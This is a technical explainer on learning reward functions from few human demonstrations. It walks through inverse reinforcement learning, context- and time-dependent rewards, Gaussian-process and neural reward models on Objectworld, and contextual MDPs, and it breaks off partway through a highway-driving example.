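# Learning reward functions that depend on context and change over time from few human demonstrations

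## Reward functions, demonstrations and the limits of a fixed weighted sum

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that uses a person's behaviour or choices to estimate what they want. The evidence may be a recording of the person doing a task, or their answers about which of two options is better. The result is a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state of the world, with higher numbers for states that satisfy the person more. A robot or program can then plan its actions to collect as much reward as possible.

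Engineers infer reward functions from demonstrations because writing them by hand is hard. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave the example of highway driving, where a driver weighs following distance, speed, lane position and the drawback of changing lanes too often. They wrote that both of them could drive, but neither could confidently specify a reward function for driving well.

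The classic methods assume that a person's trade-off is a fixed weighted sum, in which each unit of following distance and each second in the right-hand lane earns a set number of points. Everyday preferences often don't fit this assumption. The distance between a robot arm and a stove matters only when the stove is hot, a thirsty animal wants water only until it has drunk, and people change their minds. A learner that drops the fixed sum has more to learn about the same person, but few people will demonstrate a chore more than a handful of times. The hard problem is to handle context, change over time and scarce data at once.

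### States, actions and the linear reward

Most approaches describe the person's situation as a Markov decision process (see the survey by Arora and Doshi, 2021), which has a set of states and a set of actions. Each state fully describes the situation at one moment, including, for example, where the arm and cup are and how hot the stove is. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state and depend only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

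An agent receives a reward at each step, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards.

A feature is a measurable aspect of a state, such as the distance to the stove. With k features φ₁ to φₖ, a linear reward has the form

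r(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s),

where the weights w never change. This form has a convenient consequence. Add up each feature over a run of the task, discounting as before, and take the average over many runs. Abbeel and Ng call the resulting list of k numbers the feature expectations of the policy, μ(π). The value of a policy under a linear reward is then just w·μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations are worth the same whatever the weights are.

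A reward that is linear in its features can still vary nonlinearly with the quantity they describe. In their driving simulator, Abbeel and Ng divided the distance to the nearest car into ten steps and gave each step its own feature, so the ten weights could represent any curve over those steps. However, a linear reward can't make the effect of one feature depend on another. A car two lengths ahead counts the same in rain and in sunshine, unless there is a separate feature for "two lengths ahead, in rain".

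### Inferring the weights from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions from someone doing the task. Its central difficulty, which Ng and Russell (2000) called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, is that many reward functions make the same observed policy optimal. The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy equally good.

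A policy is optimal if, in every state, the value of its action is at least as high as that of any alternative. Given the policy and the transition probabilities, each of these values is a linear function of the unknown rewards, so the rewards that fit an observed policy are exactly those that satisfy a list of linear inequalities (*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2016). A reward of zero in every state satisfies them all. Doubling a reward that satisfies them, or adding a constant to it in every state, gives another that does. Ng and Russell suggested, as a heuristic, picking the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from its alternatives.

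Identifiability is the question of whether unlimited data of the same kind would single out one reward, or one class of equivalent rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts from the observation that several rewards typically remain even then. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) describes the remaining ambiguity as an arbitrary value function. For any function v of the state, each step's reward can be changed by adding v of the present state and subtracting the discount factor γ times the expected v of the next state. No choice along the way changes, because over a whole run these additions cancel except for v of the starting state.

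One remedy is to observe behavior under the same reward in two environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the condition on the two environments under which the reward can be recovered up to an added constant. This remedy requires the reward to be the same in both. If a person's preferences depend on context, they care about different things in the two environments, and comparing their behavior no longer determines the reward.

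Abbeel and Ng avoided the ambiguity by not trying to recover the true weights. Their algorithm starts from some policy and finds the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin. It computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats until the margin is small. Some mixture of the collected policies then has nearly the same feature expectations as the demonstrator. Since value is w·μ(π), that mixture earns nearly the demonstrator's reward under any linear reward with weights of bounded size, including the true one.

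They tested this on five driving styles, some of them deliberately bad, such as hitting as many cars as possible. One of them demonstrated each style for two minutes, and the learner used 15 features. The learned policies looked like the demonstrated styles in every case. This evidence is qualitative, because there was no true reward to score the policies against and the experimenters picked the final policy by inspection. It does show that a linear reward can be learned from very little data when the features suit the task.

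Real people are inconsistent, and a method that expects perfect behaviour has trouble with them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the search for a matching policy with a probability for every possible path. Where actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a path ζ is

P(ζ | w) = exp(w·f_ζ) / Z(w),

where f_ζ is the sum of the features along the path and Z(w) is the total of the numerators over all paths. Equally good paths are equally likely, and better ones are exponentially more so. Among all distributions that reproduce the demonstrator's average feature counts, this one has the greatest entropy, meaning that it adds no preference beyond those counts. The learner picks the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. Its rule for improving them is simple: raise the weight of any feature that the demonstrations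 contain more of than the model currently predicts, and lower the others. At the best fit the two counts agree, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee carries over.

A closely related model, Boltzmann rationality, applies the exponential at each step, so the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. The two models can give the same route different probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. The step-by-step model splits evenly at the first fork, so the lone route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each. Most IRL algorithms assume strict optimality, Boltzmann rationality or a causal version of the entropy principle, according to AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023).

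Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, with 22 features for road types, speeds, lanes and turns. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips, roughly 1,850, and tested on the other 7,403. The predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route driven, against 77.3% for the step-by-step model and 72.4% for a model that always predicts the fastest route. These modest gains come from a single set of weights pooled over all 25 drivers and every hour of the day, so the model represents a driver who avoids a bridge only at rush hour as one who mildly dislikes bridges. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues turned to utilities that depend on context in a companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie*.

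Preference learning works from comparisons in place of demonstrations. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The probability that a person chooses one path over another depends only on the difference in reward. If the difference is zero, each path has a 50% chance of being chosen, and if it is 0.7, the path with the higher reward has about a 67% chance. The learner adjusts the reward to make the answers it received as probable as possible. This is the same path model limited to two paths, whereas a person giving a demonstration in effect picks one path as better than all the others.

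### The cold stove and the hot stove

*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) describes a way to teach a robot how context changes the importance of features. It starts with the example of a robot arm in a kitchen. The arm can pass freely over a stove that is off, but should keep some distance while the stove warms up and more when it is on high. A simplified version with two paths and invented numbers shows where the linear reward fails.

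The short path goes over the stove, so its distance from the stove is d = 0, and it has no travel penalty. The detour has d = 1 and a travel penalty of 0.3. A linear reward with weight w on distance gives the short path 0 and the detour w − 0.3. The person wants the short path when the stove is cold, which requires w < 0.3, and the detour when it is hot, which requires w > 0.3, so no fixed w fits both preferences.

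Adding heat to the sum as a feature in its own right does not help. Write h = 0 for a cold stove and h = 1 for a hot one. A term u·h adds the same amount to both paths, because the stove is equally hot whichever way the arm goes, and so it drops out of the comparison. The sum needs the product of heat and distance, with a weight v of its own:

r = −(travel cost) + w·d + v·h·d.

| Stove | Wanted path | Detour's lead, linear reward | Detour's lead, with product | Detour's lead at w = 0, v = 1 |
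|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold (h = 0) | Short | w − 0.3 | w − 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Hot (h = 1) | Detour | w − 0.3 | w + v − 0.3 | 0.7 |

Any w below 0.3 with w + v above 0.3 now produces both choices. This reward is context-dependent, meaning that a feature's effect depends on the rest of the state or on an outside condition.

Without the product, a standard maximum-entropy learner given one demonstration with a cold stove and one with a hot stove fits w = 0.3. This makes the two paths equally good, so the learner predicts each with 50% probability in both contexts. A hundred demonstrations of each kind lead to the same fit. With four cold demonstrations and one hot one, the best fit gives the detour a probability of 20% in both contexts, which puts w at about −1.09. A robot planning with that weight goes straight over the hot stove, and the negative weight rewards it for being close to any stove,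 hot or cold.

Feature matching also fails when a robot matches the person's feature averages but gets every choice wrong. If the stove is hot half the time, the person's average distance is 0.5 and the average travel cost is 0.15. A robot that takes the detour when the stove is cold and the short path when it is hot has the same averages. With w = 0 and v = 1, however, the person's average reward is 0.35 and the robot's is −0.15. The average of the product h·d distinguishes them, since it is 0.5 for the person and 0 for the robot.

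Abbeel and Ng allowed for rewards that a weighted sum of the features cannot express exactly. They proved that the loss in performance is at most of the order of the largest gap between the true reward and its best linear approximation. This bound helps little in the kitchen example. The value of distance is 0 when the stove is cold and 1 when it is hot, so the best fixed weight, 0.5, is wrong by 0.5 in each case, while the two paths differ by only a few tenths.

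### What the repair costs

The stove example has one context variable and one feature that responds to it, but real kitchens have more. Suppose five yes-or-no variables might matter (stove hot, cup full, knife in hand, child in the room, floor wet) and the reward has three features. The five variables produce 2⁵ = 32 contexts, so a learner that fits separate weights in each context must estimate 32 × 3 = 96 weights.

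Products of a context variable and a feature require far fewer weights. There are 15 such pairings, so with the three base weights the total is 18.

Five demonstrations, each given in a single context, cover at most five of the 32 contexts. If each context has separate weights, the demonstrations provide no evidence about at least 81 of the 96 weights. If the contexts are left to chance and are equally common, some will repeat, and it takes about 130 demonstrations on average to see all 32.

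Products let evidence from one context inform the weights in another, but five demonstrations are still too few to determine all 18 numbers. Each feature has six unknowns, its base weight and five interactions. Even if every demonstration revealed the exact weights in its context, five contexts would give only five equations for each feature's six unknowns. Six well-chosen contexts would be enough (one with every variable off, then one with each variable on by itself), and the model would then predict the weights in the other 26. In practice, a demonstration reveals much less. For example, a detour round a hot stove shows only that w + v is above 0.3.

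The saving also depends on context effects adding up. If closeness to a laptop matters only when the cup is full and the floor is wet, no sum of separate effects for "full" and "wet" can express that. Allowing every pair of context variables to act jointly on each feature adds 30 numbers, for a total of 48, and allowing all combinations brings the total back to 96.

How quickly the need for data grows with the number of features is less clear than these counts suggest. Abbeel and Ng proved that 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough to come within ε of the demonstrator's value with probability 1 − δ. For an error of a tenth of the largest possible value and 95% confidence, that is about 2,900 demonstrations for 3 features, 24,000 for 18 and 158,000 for 96. These are worst-case guarantees, but in a simulated grid with 64 features, their method came close to the demonstrator's performance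 after only a few demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues claim that their model's error bounds grow only with the logarithm of the number of features. A long list of features may therefore be practical when most of the weights are near zero. None of these bounds covers a context that is absent from the demonstrations and shares no weights with one that appears in them.

The opposite strategy is to drop hand-picked features and let a neural network compute the reward from the raw state. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) takes this approach and describes the linear form in earlier work as a structural bias. Such a network can represent the product of heat and distance without being given it as a feature, but it can also represent many other functions. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by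 Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person who shows a robot once how to carry a cup away from a laptop. The robot might conclude that it should stay far from laptops, that cups should stay upright, or that the person likes curved movements. It needs many varied demonstrations to rule out the wrong interpretations. A good set of features rules them out in advance, but may omit something the person cares about. Every alternative to the fixed sum has to compromise between these two strategies, and with five demonstrations, the learned reward depends mostly on which assumptions are chosen.

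### Dependence on the state, on history and on time

In the stove example, the reward depends on heat, which is part of the present state. The reward therefore still assigns one number to each state, and the Markov decision process framework still applies. The particular weighted sum was just not expressive enough. Abbeel and Ng point out that a linear reward can represent any reward function in the extreme case where every state-action pair has its own feature. How much the learner knows about the context varies. Someone may label it, it may be one of dozens of recorded quantities with no indication that it is the one that matters, or it may not be recorded at all.

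A history-dependent reward depends on earlier events as well as the present state. Suppose a drink is worth 1 to a thirsty animal and 0 once it has drunk. The animal stands at the same spout in the same posture both times, so a reward based only on its position can't be right for both visits. Adding whether the animal has drunk to the state restores an ordinary reward, which is 1 at the spout if it hasn't drunk and 0 if it has. The same method works for any dependence on the past, because the state can include the entire history if necessary. As with context, though, these additions increase the number of states. Recording whether each of five events has happened multiplies the number by 32, and if the state includes the entire history, no state occurs twice in a run. Someone therefore has to decide which events are worth recording, or the learner has to find out.

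A non-stationary reward changes with time itself, so the same state with the same relevant history can have different rewards on different days. If a robot records the cause of the change, it can treat that cause as context. Suppose a family starts keeping its distance from the stove, hot or cold, on the day a baby arrives. A robot that detects the baby can add the baby's presence as a variable and multiply it by distance from the stove. If the robot detects neither the baby nor anything else that changed when the baby arrived, only the date distinguishes the days before from the days after.

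Because the date is always known, a reward that changes over time can be written as an ordinary reward by including the date in the state. But each date occurs only once, so weights fitted to Monday carry no information about Tuesday unless the learner assumes something about how the two days are related.

In ten days of data, the person takes the detour round a cold stove on the first five days and the short path on the last five. A fixed reward fits this record best when it values the two paths equally, which gives the record a probability of 1 in 1,024. Any other ordering of five detours and five short paths has the same probability, so the model can't distinguish a clean change of mind from dithering. If the reward instead switches once, after the fifth day, and the person has a 95% chance each day of taking the currently preferred path, the probability of the record rises to about 60%.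 But if the reward can switch on any day, the model can fit each of the 1,024 possible records equally well and can't predict day eleven. The learner therefore has to assume some limit on change, such as slow drift or a small number of switches.

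## Objectworld: learning a reward in which features interact

When the recorded state includes the context, a learner can fit a more flexible function of the features instead of a weighted sum. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011) tested this idea in Objectworld, a simulated grid where being near one kind of object is good or bad depending on what else is nearby.

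Objectworld is a 32 × 32 grid. At each step the agent moves to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is, but 30% of the time it goes in a different, random direction instead. Randomly placed objects each have an outer and an inner colour. The true reward depends only on the distances to the nearest objects with outer colours 1 and 2. It is positive in cells that are both within 3 cells of outer colour 1 and within 2 cells of outer colour 2, negative in cells that meet only the first condition, and zero everywhere else. The inner colours and any other outer colours are distractors. The learner receives the distance to the nearest object of each outer colour and each inner colour, and must learn which distances affect the reward.

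### Three cells that defeat a weighted sum

In this example, the positive and negative rewards are +1 and −1, and three cells differ only in their distances to colours 1 and 2.

| Distance to colour 1 | Distance to colour 2 | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |

Both distances grow by 2 from each row to the next, so a linear reward changes by the same amount each time. Its value for the middle cell is therefore always the average of the other two, and no choice of weights can make the middle cell the worst of the three. If the linear reward matches the true reward in the first and last cells, it gives the middle cell 0.5, but the true value is −1.

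Dividing the distances into steps, as Abbeel and Ng did for their driving simulator, solves only part of the problem. Levine and colleagues ran a version with a yes-or-no feature for every distance threshold, 128 features in all for two colours. A linear reward on these features fits the three cells. But in the true reward, being near colour 2 adds 2 points to a cell that is near colour 1 and nothing to other cells, while a linear reward has to add the same amount in both cases. A least-squares fit that weights the four combinations of near and far equally gives 0.5 to every cell near colour 2 and −0.5 to every other cell, whether or not the cell is near colour 1.

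### A Gaussian process prior over rewards

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It lets a learner start from the assumption that states with similar features probably have similar rewards, without fixing the shape of the function. The rewards of any set of states follow a joint normal distribution, and a formula called the kernel gives the covariance between the rewards of two states with features x and x′:

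k(x, x′) = β · exp(−½ Σₖ λₖ (xₖ − x′ₖ)²).

The number β controls how widely rewards vary overall. Each feature has a relevance weight λₖ, which the method learns from the data. If two cells differ by 2 in one feature and agree in the rest, the correlation between their rewards is exp(−2λₖ). This is 1 when λₖ is 0, about 0.82 when it is 0.1, and about 0.14 when it is 1. If a distractor colour has a weight of 0, what the learner infers at one cell carries over to cells that differ only in their distance from that colour.

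The exponential of a sum is a product, so the kernel multiplies one similarity per feature. Evidence about one cell's reward therefore affects the estimate for another cell only if the two are close in every relevant feature. Evidence about a cell beside both colours has little effect on the estimate for a cell beside colour 1 alone, so the two can have opposite rewards. Unlike the stove example, this doesn't require listing the product of the two distances as a feature.

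In ordinary regression with a Gaussian process, the data include noisy values of the function. Here the learner sees only actions. Levine and colleagues handle this by treating the rewards at a limited set of points, called inducing points, as unknowns:

1. Choose the inducing points. They used the feature values of every state in the demonstrations, plus some random states.
2. Guess a reward for each inducing point (together, the list u) and values for β and the relevance weights.
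3. Fill in the reward of every other state with the average that the Gaussian process predicts from u, which is r = K_ru K_uu⁻¹ u. K_uu holds the kernel values between inducing points, and K_ru those between all states and the inducing points.
4. Compute how a noisy but purposeful agent would behave under r, and how probable the demonstrated actions are.
5. Adjust the guesses in the direction that improves the score below, and repeat from step 3.

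The score is a joint log-likelihood:

log P(demonstrations | r) + log P(u | β, λ) + log P(β, λ).

The maximum-entropy model gives the probability of the demonstrations one action at a time. An action's probability is exp(Q − V), where Q is the expected total reward after taking it, including a bonus for keeping later choices random, and V is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over all actions. The middle term equals −½ uᵀK_uu⁻¹u − ½ log|K_uu| plus a constant. It lowers the score when similar points have very different rewards, or when the kernel is so flexible that hardly any points count as similar. The last term includes a penalty of Σ log(1 + λₖ), which favours rewards that depend on few features.

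Some implementation details affect how widely the results apply. As all relevance weights shrink to zero, the middle term can grow without limit, so Levine and colleagues added a small amount of noise to the positions of the inducing points and a further penalty to block that solution. The score can also have several peaks, so they restarted the search from random positions to find a good one. Inverting K_uu takes time proportional to the cube of the number of inducing points, so using 64 points instead of all 1,024 cells makes that step about 4,000 times faster.

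They also changed the kernel for the raw distances. The plain version favours rewards that vary smoothly, but Objectworld's reward jumps at distances of 2 and 3 cells. They passed each distance through an S-shaped curve whose centre and steepness the method learns, which lets the reward change sharply in one narrow range and stay flat elsewhere. Objectworld's reward behaves much like this, so the learner started with a helpful assumption about it.

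### Sixteen short paths, new grids and a highway

Levine and colleagues gave each method between 4 and 128 demonstrations of eight steps each. They generated these from the maximum-entropy policy for the true reward, so their learner's model of the demonstrator was exactly right. To score a learned reward, they computed the best policy under it and measured how much less true reward that policy earned than the best possible one. They repeated each test on eight random grids, then applied each learned reward to four more grids with the objects in new places.

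With 16 or more demonstrations, the Gaussian process rewards consistently performed as well as the true reward. Sixteen demonstrations contain 128 steps, on a grid of 1,024 cells. Linear maximum-entropy IRL improved with more data but always performed worse than the Gaussian process. A variant that pushes small weights towards zero did better than the standard linear method but still could not express the interaction between features. The gap between the linear methods and the Gaussian process widened when the features were raw distances. With 32 demonstrations, the Gaussian process also stayed accurate as the number of colours rose from 2 to 12, at which point 22 of the 24 distances were distractors.

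In the highway experiment, the rule is to drive as fast as possible, but never at more than twice the speed of traffic within two car lengths of a police vehicle. Whether speed is good or bad therefore depends on whether police are nearby. With the yes-or-no features, the Gaussian process was only modestly better than earlier methods on the roads it had trained on, but far better on new roads. A linear reward can match behaviour on one road by relying on chance correlations between features, which don't hold on the next road. Levine and colleagues also collected up to 16 demonstrations from people trying to follow the rule. The Gaussian process did about as well with these as with the simulated ones, which is some evidence that the model of noisy behaviour is not badly wrong for humans.

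Levine and colleagues acknowledged that they had chosen tasks that were hard for weighted sums, and expected linear methods to perform comparably when someone already knows features whose sum gives the reward. In *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012), the linear version of the method needed fewer demonstrations than the Gaussian process version when suitable features were available, but the Gaussian process version could work with much less informative features.

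### A neural network on the same grid

*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network that computes a state's reward from its features. Training applies Ziebart and colleagues' rule to states instead of features, so the difference between demonstrated and predicted visits to a state determines whether its reward should rise or fall. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, converts these differences into changes to the network's weights. If the network has only a single linear layer, the method is the same as Ziebart and colleagues'.

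On Objectworld, the Gaussian process learned a good reward from few demonstrations, while the network with two hidden layers needed more to match it. The network also overfitted very slightly more than the Gaussian process when Wulfmeier and colleagues added distractor colours. But the time the network takes to compute the reward of a new state doesn't depend on how many demonstrations it was trained on, whereas a Gaussian process takes longer the more inducing points it has.

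Their second test, Binaryworld, violates the kernel's assumption that cells with similar features have similar rewards. Each cell is red or blue, and its features are the nine colours in the 3 × 3 block around it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. Changing one colour can therefore turn a positive reward negative, and two patterns with four blue cells have the same reward even if they differ in eight of the nine places. With 128 demonstrations, the network reconstructed the reward accurately. The Gaussian process was right for some patterns it had encountered and wrong for those it hadn't, and it needed many more demonstrations to cover the 512 possible patterns.

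So the network needs more data than the kernel method when the kernel's assumption is true, as in Objectworld, and less when the assumption is false. It also needs more demonstrations without hand-made features. When Wulfmeier and colleagues gave a five-layer network only the objects' locations, so that it had to learn the distances itself, it approached the earlier accuracy only with additional demonstrations. They argued that this extra demand would be unimportant for robots that gather data autonomously. That may be true for a vehicle that records its driver all day, but not for a robot that a person shows a chore five times.

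The training rule causes a further weakness. In a state that no demonstration reaches, the demonstrated count is zero, so the difference can't be positive and any direct pressure on that state's reward is downwards. *CWAE-IRL* (2019) compared several methods on a 10 × 10 Objectworld and found that the deep method did tend to assign negative rewards to places the demonstrations had rarely visited. A person may avoid a place because they dislike it or may have had no reason to go there, and with few demonstrations this ambiguity applies to most states.

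### Flexible rewards with few demonstrations in 2025 and 2026

These early experiments used small grids with hand-made features. Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, returned to the 32 × 32 Objectworld with a reward that has only one parameter per feature. They treat the features φ of a state and the parameters θ as two points, and set the reward to −½d², where d is the distance between them. With ordinary distance this is a sum of one term per feature, so no features interact. In hyperbolic space, a curved geometry, the distance becomes

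d = arcosh(√(1 + |φ|²) · √(1 + |θ|²) − φ·θ),

for the simplest choice of curvature. The square root mixes the features together, so the effect of one depends on the others.

Rusu and colleagues report that the hyperbolic rewards outperformed both linear maximum-entropy IRL and the neural network, on the training grids and on new ones. They did not include a Gaussian process in the comparison. The hyperbolic rewards' success is surprising because they can't represent Objectworld's true reward. Along any straight line in feature space, a hyperbolic reward rises to a single peak and then falls, so it can't give the lowest of the three rewards to the middle cell in the table above, either. The network can represent the true reward but did worse, evidently because a rough approximation with few parameters was easier to learn from these data.

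Rusu and colleagues found something similar in recordings of 26 visitors to a ceramics gallery at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art. The features were the distances to 13 exhibits and the visitor's position. After training on 18 of the paths, a hyperbolic reward with 15 parameters predicted the four test paths better than a network with 1,601, though four paths are too few to rank the methods with confidence. They then varied the distances to two exhibits, held everything else fixed, and subtracted the best additive approximation from the learned reward. Only the hyperbolic rewards left an appreciable remainder. The network could represent interactions but learned an almost additive reward. Across pairs of exhibits, the strength of the hyperbolic interactions had a correlation of 0.52 with visitors' tendency to approach both, compared with 0.21 for the network.

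Small datasets can also create spurious correlations, leading a learner to rely on something that merely accompanied what the person cared about. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) shows this using comparisons rather than demonstrations. The task is to pick the odd one out of five foods, four of which belong to the same category. If the four are always fruit in training, the rule "choose whatever isn't fruit" is always right. A language-based reward model trained this way often did no better than guessing (20%) on other categories, probably because it had learned this rule.

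The same problem occurs in robotics. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), several models had to learn a feature for closeness to a laptop from corrections to a robot's movement. All of them instead assigned high values to the places where the laptop and a cup had started. Flexibility is not the only cause, because the ambiguity also arises with a linear reward. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses such a reward and addresses the same ambiguity as the earlier example of the cup and the laptop. It uses a language model to infer the broader intention, such as keeping liquids away from anything that water can damage.

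Levine and colleagues' relevance weights can't resolve such a case. Suppose the laptop stays in one place throughout the demonstrations, and the features include both the distance to the laptop and the distance to that spot on the table. The two distances are equal in every recorded state, so with the plain kernel only the sum of their relevance weights affects the fit. The penalty on relevance is smaller when one feature has all the weight (log 3 for weights of 2 and 0, against log 4 for 1 and 1). This pushes the learner towards a single feature, but either one gives the same score. If the learner chooses the distance to the spot and someone then moves the laptop, the robot will avoid the empty spot instead of the laptop. More demonstrations can break the tie only if the laptop is somewhere else in some of them, though a few of those could be enough.

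Restricting what the reward can depend on is one way to reduce the problem. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, observe that reward models trained on images tend to memorise what the training scenes looked like. Their method tracks points on the gripper and the relevant objects, and expresses their positions relative to an object. A language model proposes a short program that scores progress from these movements, and a numerical search sets the program's thresholds and weights. Rewards learned from five demonstrations per task carried over to new positions, camera angles and objects in three real-world tests. The program can't rely on most of the background because the tracked points leave it out, but they would also leave out an object that matters, such as a hot stove, unless someone had marked it as relevant.

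Objectworld places its objects at random, so the distances to different colours vary separately within a single grid, and even 16 short paths can pass through many combinations of distances. In a kitchen, though, the laptop, the stove and the person's habits may stay the same from one demonstration to the next. With a flexible function of the state, the designer doesn't have to specify in advance how features combine, but the data still have to contain the combinations that distinguish one explanation from another. Such a function also can't represent a change of mind that the state doesn't record.

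## Learning from a handful of demonstrations by using other contexts and tasks

If a person's laptop never moves, their demonstrations can't show a robot whether the laptop or its spot on the table matters. Demonstrations from other people or of other tasks may include cases where the laptop is somewhere else. One way to use them is to fit a single rule that turns any observed context into a reward. Another is to train a learner on many tasks until it can infer a new reward from one or a few demonstrations. A third method, from July 2026, trains a classifier on other tasks to recognise skilled behaviour and uses its output as part of the reward for the new task.

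### One matrix for every observed context

A contextual Markov decision process is a family of decision processes, one for each value of a context c. The context can change the reward, the transition probabilities or both. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) defines the context as a part of the state that stays constant throughout an episode (one run of the task from start to finish). *Inverse reinforcement learning in contextual MDPs* (Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues, 2021) studies how to infer the reward when the learner can observe the context. In its main example, a hospital patient's age and weight don't change during treatment but affect which blood pressure counts as healthy.

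The reward has the form

r(s, c) = cᵀWφ(s) = Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ cᵢ φⱼ(s),

where c is a list of d numbers, φ is the usual list of k features, and W is a matrix with d rows and k columns that is the same in every context. The theory assumes that the entries of c are non-negative and add up to 1. Each context is then a mixture of d basic contexts, and each row of W holds the feature weights for one of them.

In the stove example, the basic contexts are a cold stove and a fully hot one, so a stove at a fraction h of full heat has c = (1 − h, h). The features are the distance from the stove and the directness of the path. The short path has φ = (0, 1) and the detour has φ = (1, 0). This matrix gives the same preferences as before:

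| Row of W | Weight on distance | Weight on directness |
|---|---|---|
| Cold stove | 0 | 0.3 |
| Hot stove | 1 | 0.3 |

At heat h, the mixture of the two rows is (h, 0.3), so the detour leads by h − 0.3. At half heat the lead is 0.2, so a robot that has W takes the detour even if nobody has demonstrated the task at that heat.

The sum in the formula has dk weights, one for each product of a context entry and a feature, so this is the same fix as multiplying heat by distance. It also assumes that context effects are additive.

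### Fitting the matrix

The learner needs to know how actions change the state in each context. It can then compute the best policy under its current W and compare that policy's feature expectations, μ_agent, with the person's, μ_person. The loss is the average over contexts of

cᵀW(μ_agent − μ_person).

This is never negative, because the agent's policy is the best one under W. It is zero when the person's behaviour is also optimal under W. Belogolovsky and colleagues proved that the loss is convex, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. The loss has no derivative at the kinks where the agent's best policy changes, so the learner uses a subgradient, which is the slope of a flat surface that touches the loss and never rises above it. For one context, the subgradient's entry in row i and column j is cᵢ times the agent's excess of feature j over the person's.

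Suppose the learner starts with (0, 0.3) in both rows, so it ignores heat. A person demonstrates the detour round a hot stove, where c = (0, 1). The agent would have taken the short path, so the difference in features is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the loss is 0.3. The subgradient is zero in the cold row and (−1, 1) in the hot row. Subtracting 0.4 times the subgradient changes the hot row to (0.4, −0.1). The agent now takes the detour round a hot stove and still takes the short path over a cold one, so the loss is zero in both contexts.

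However, the learned matrix favours the detour only above 37.5% heat, whereas the person prefers it above 30%. A demonstration at 35% heat would reveal the error, but more demonstrations with a cold or fully hot stove would not, no matter how many were given.

A matrix of zeros also has zero loss, which is the degeneracy that Ng and Russell described. Rescaling W to length 1 after each step avoids this solution without changing any choices.

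One demonstration per context is enough for an unbiased estimate of each step. After T steps, the upper bound on the error is proportional to √(dk/T), so halving the bound takes four times as many demonstrations. A variant that keeps the entries of W positive and makes them add up to 1 replaces dk with its logarithm in this bound.

Belogolovsky and colleagues also adapted the ellipsoid method. It begins with a ball that contains every matrix with entries between −1 and 1, and takes the centre as its estimate of W. The agent acts on this estimate in each context, and the person demonstrates only if the agent's policy is worse than theirs by more than ε. The demonstration is better than the agent's policy under the true W but not under the estimate, so the learner can discard every matrix on one side of a cut through the centre. It then encloses the remaining half in the smallest possible ellipsoid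 and takes the new centre as its estimate.

For a two-by-two matrix, each cut reduces the volume by at least 9.5%. Since the method never discards a small region around the true W, the number of corrections is at most

2dk(dk + 1) · ln(4k√(dk) / ((1 − γ)ε)).

With (1 − γ)ε = 0.1, a shortfall of about 0.1 in reward per step, the bound is 203 corrections for a two-by-two matrix and about 1,060 for a three-by-three one. This version also requires the person to evaluate the agent's whole policy and supply exact feature expectations. If the person can only correct single actions and show short runs, the bound grows with 1/ε² instead of log(1/ε).

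Another version of the bound lets the person's weights vary over time, provided each weight stays within (1 − γ)ε/(8k) of a fixed value. With the same tolerance and three features, that margin is about 0.004 on a scale from −1 to 1. This version therefore covers small inconsistencies or slight differences between experts, but not larger changes in preferences.

### Driving and sepsis treatment

The first detailed test was a simulated three-lane highway with one slower car. The features were speed, avoiding a collision and staying on the road. The context set the driver's priorities, as when an ambulance values speed and may leave the road while a bus puts safety first. In one experiment the true matrix, before rescaling, was:

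| Basic context | Speed | No collision | On the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | −0.75 |

The first driver resembles the bus, the second likes collisions, and the third resembles an ambulance that prefers to be off the road. Mixing the first and third equally gives weights of −0.125, 0.875 and 0, which describe a driver that avoids collisions and doesn't care about the road.

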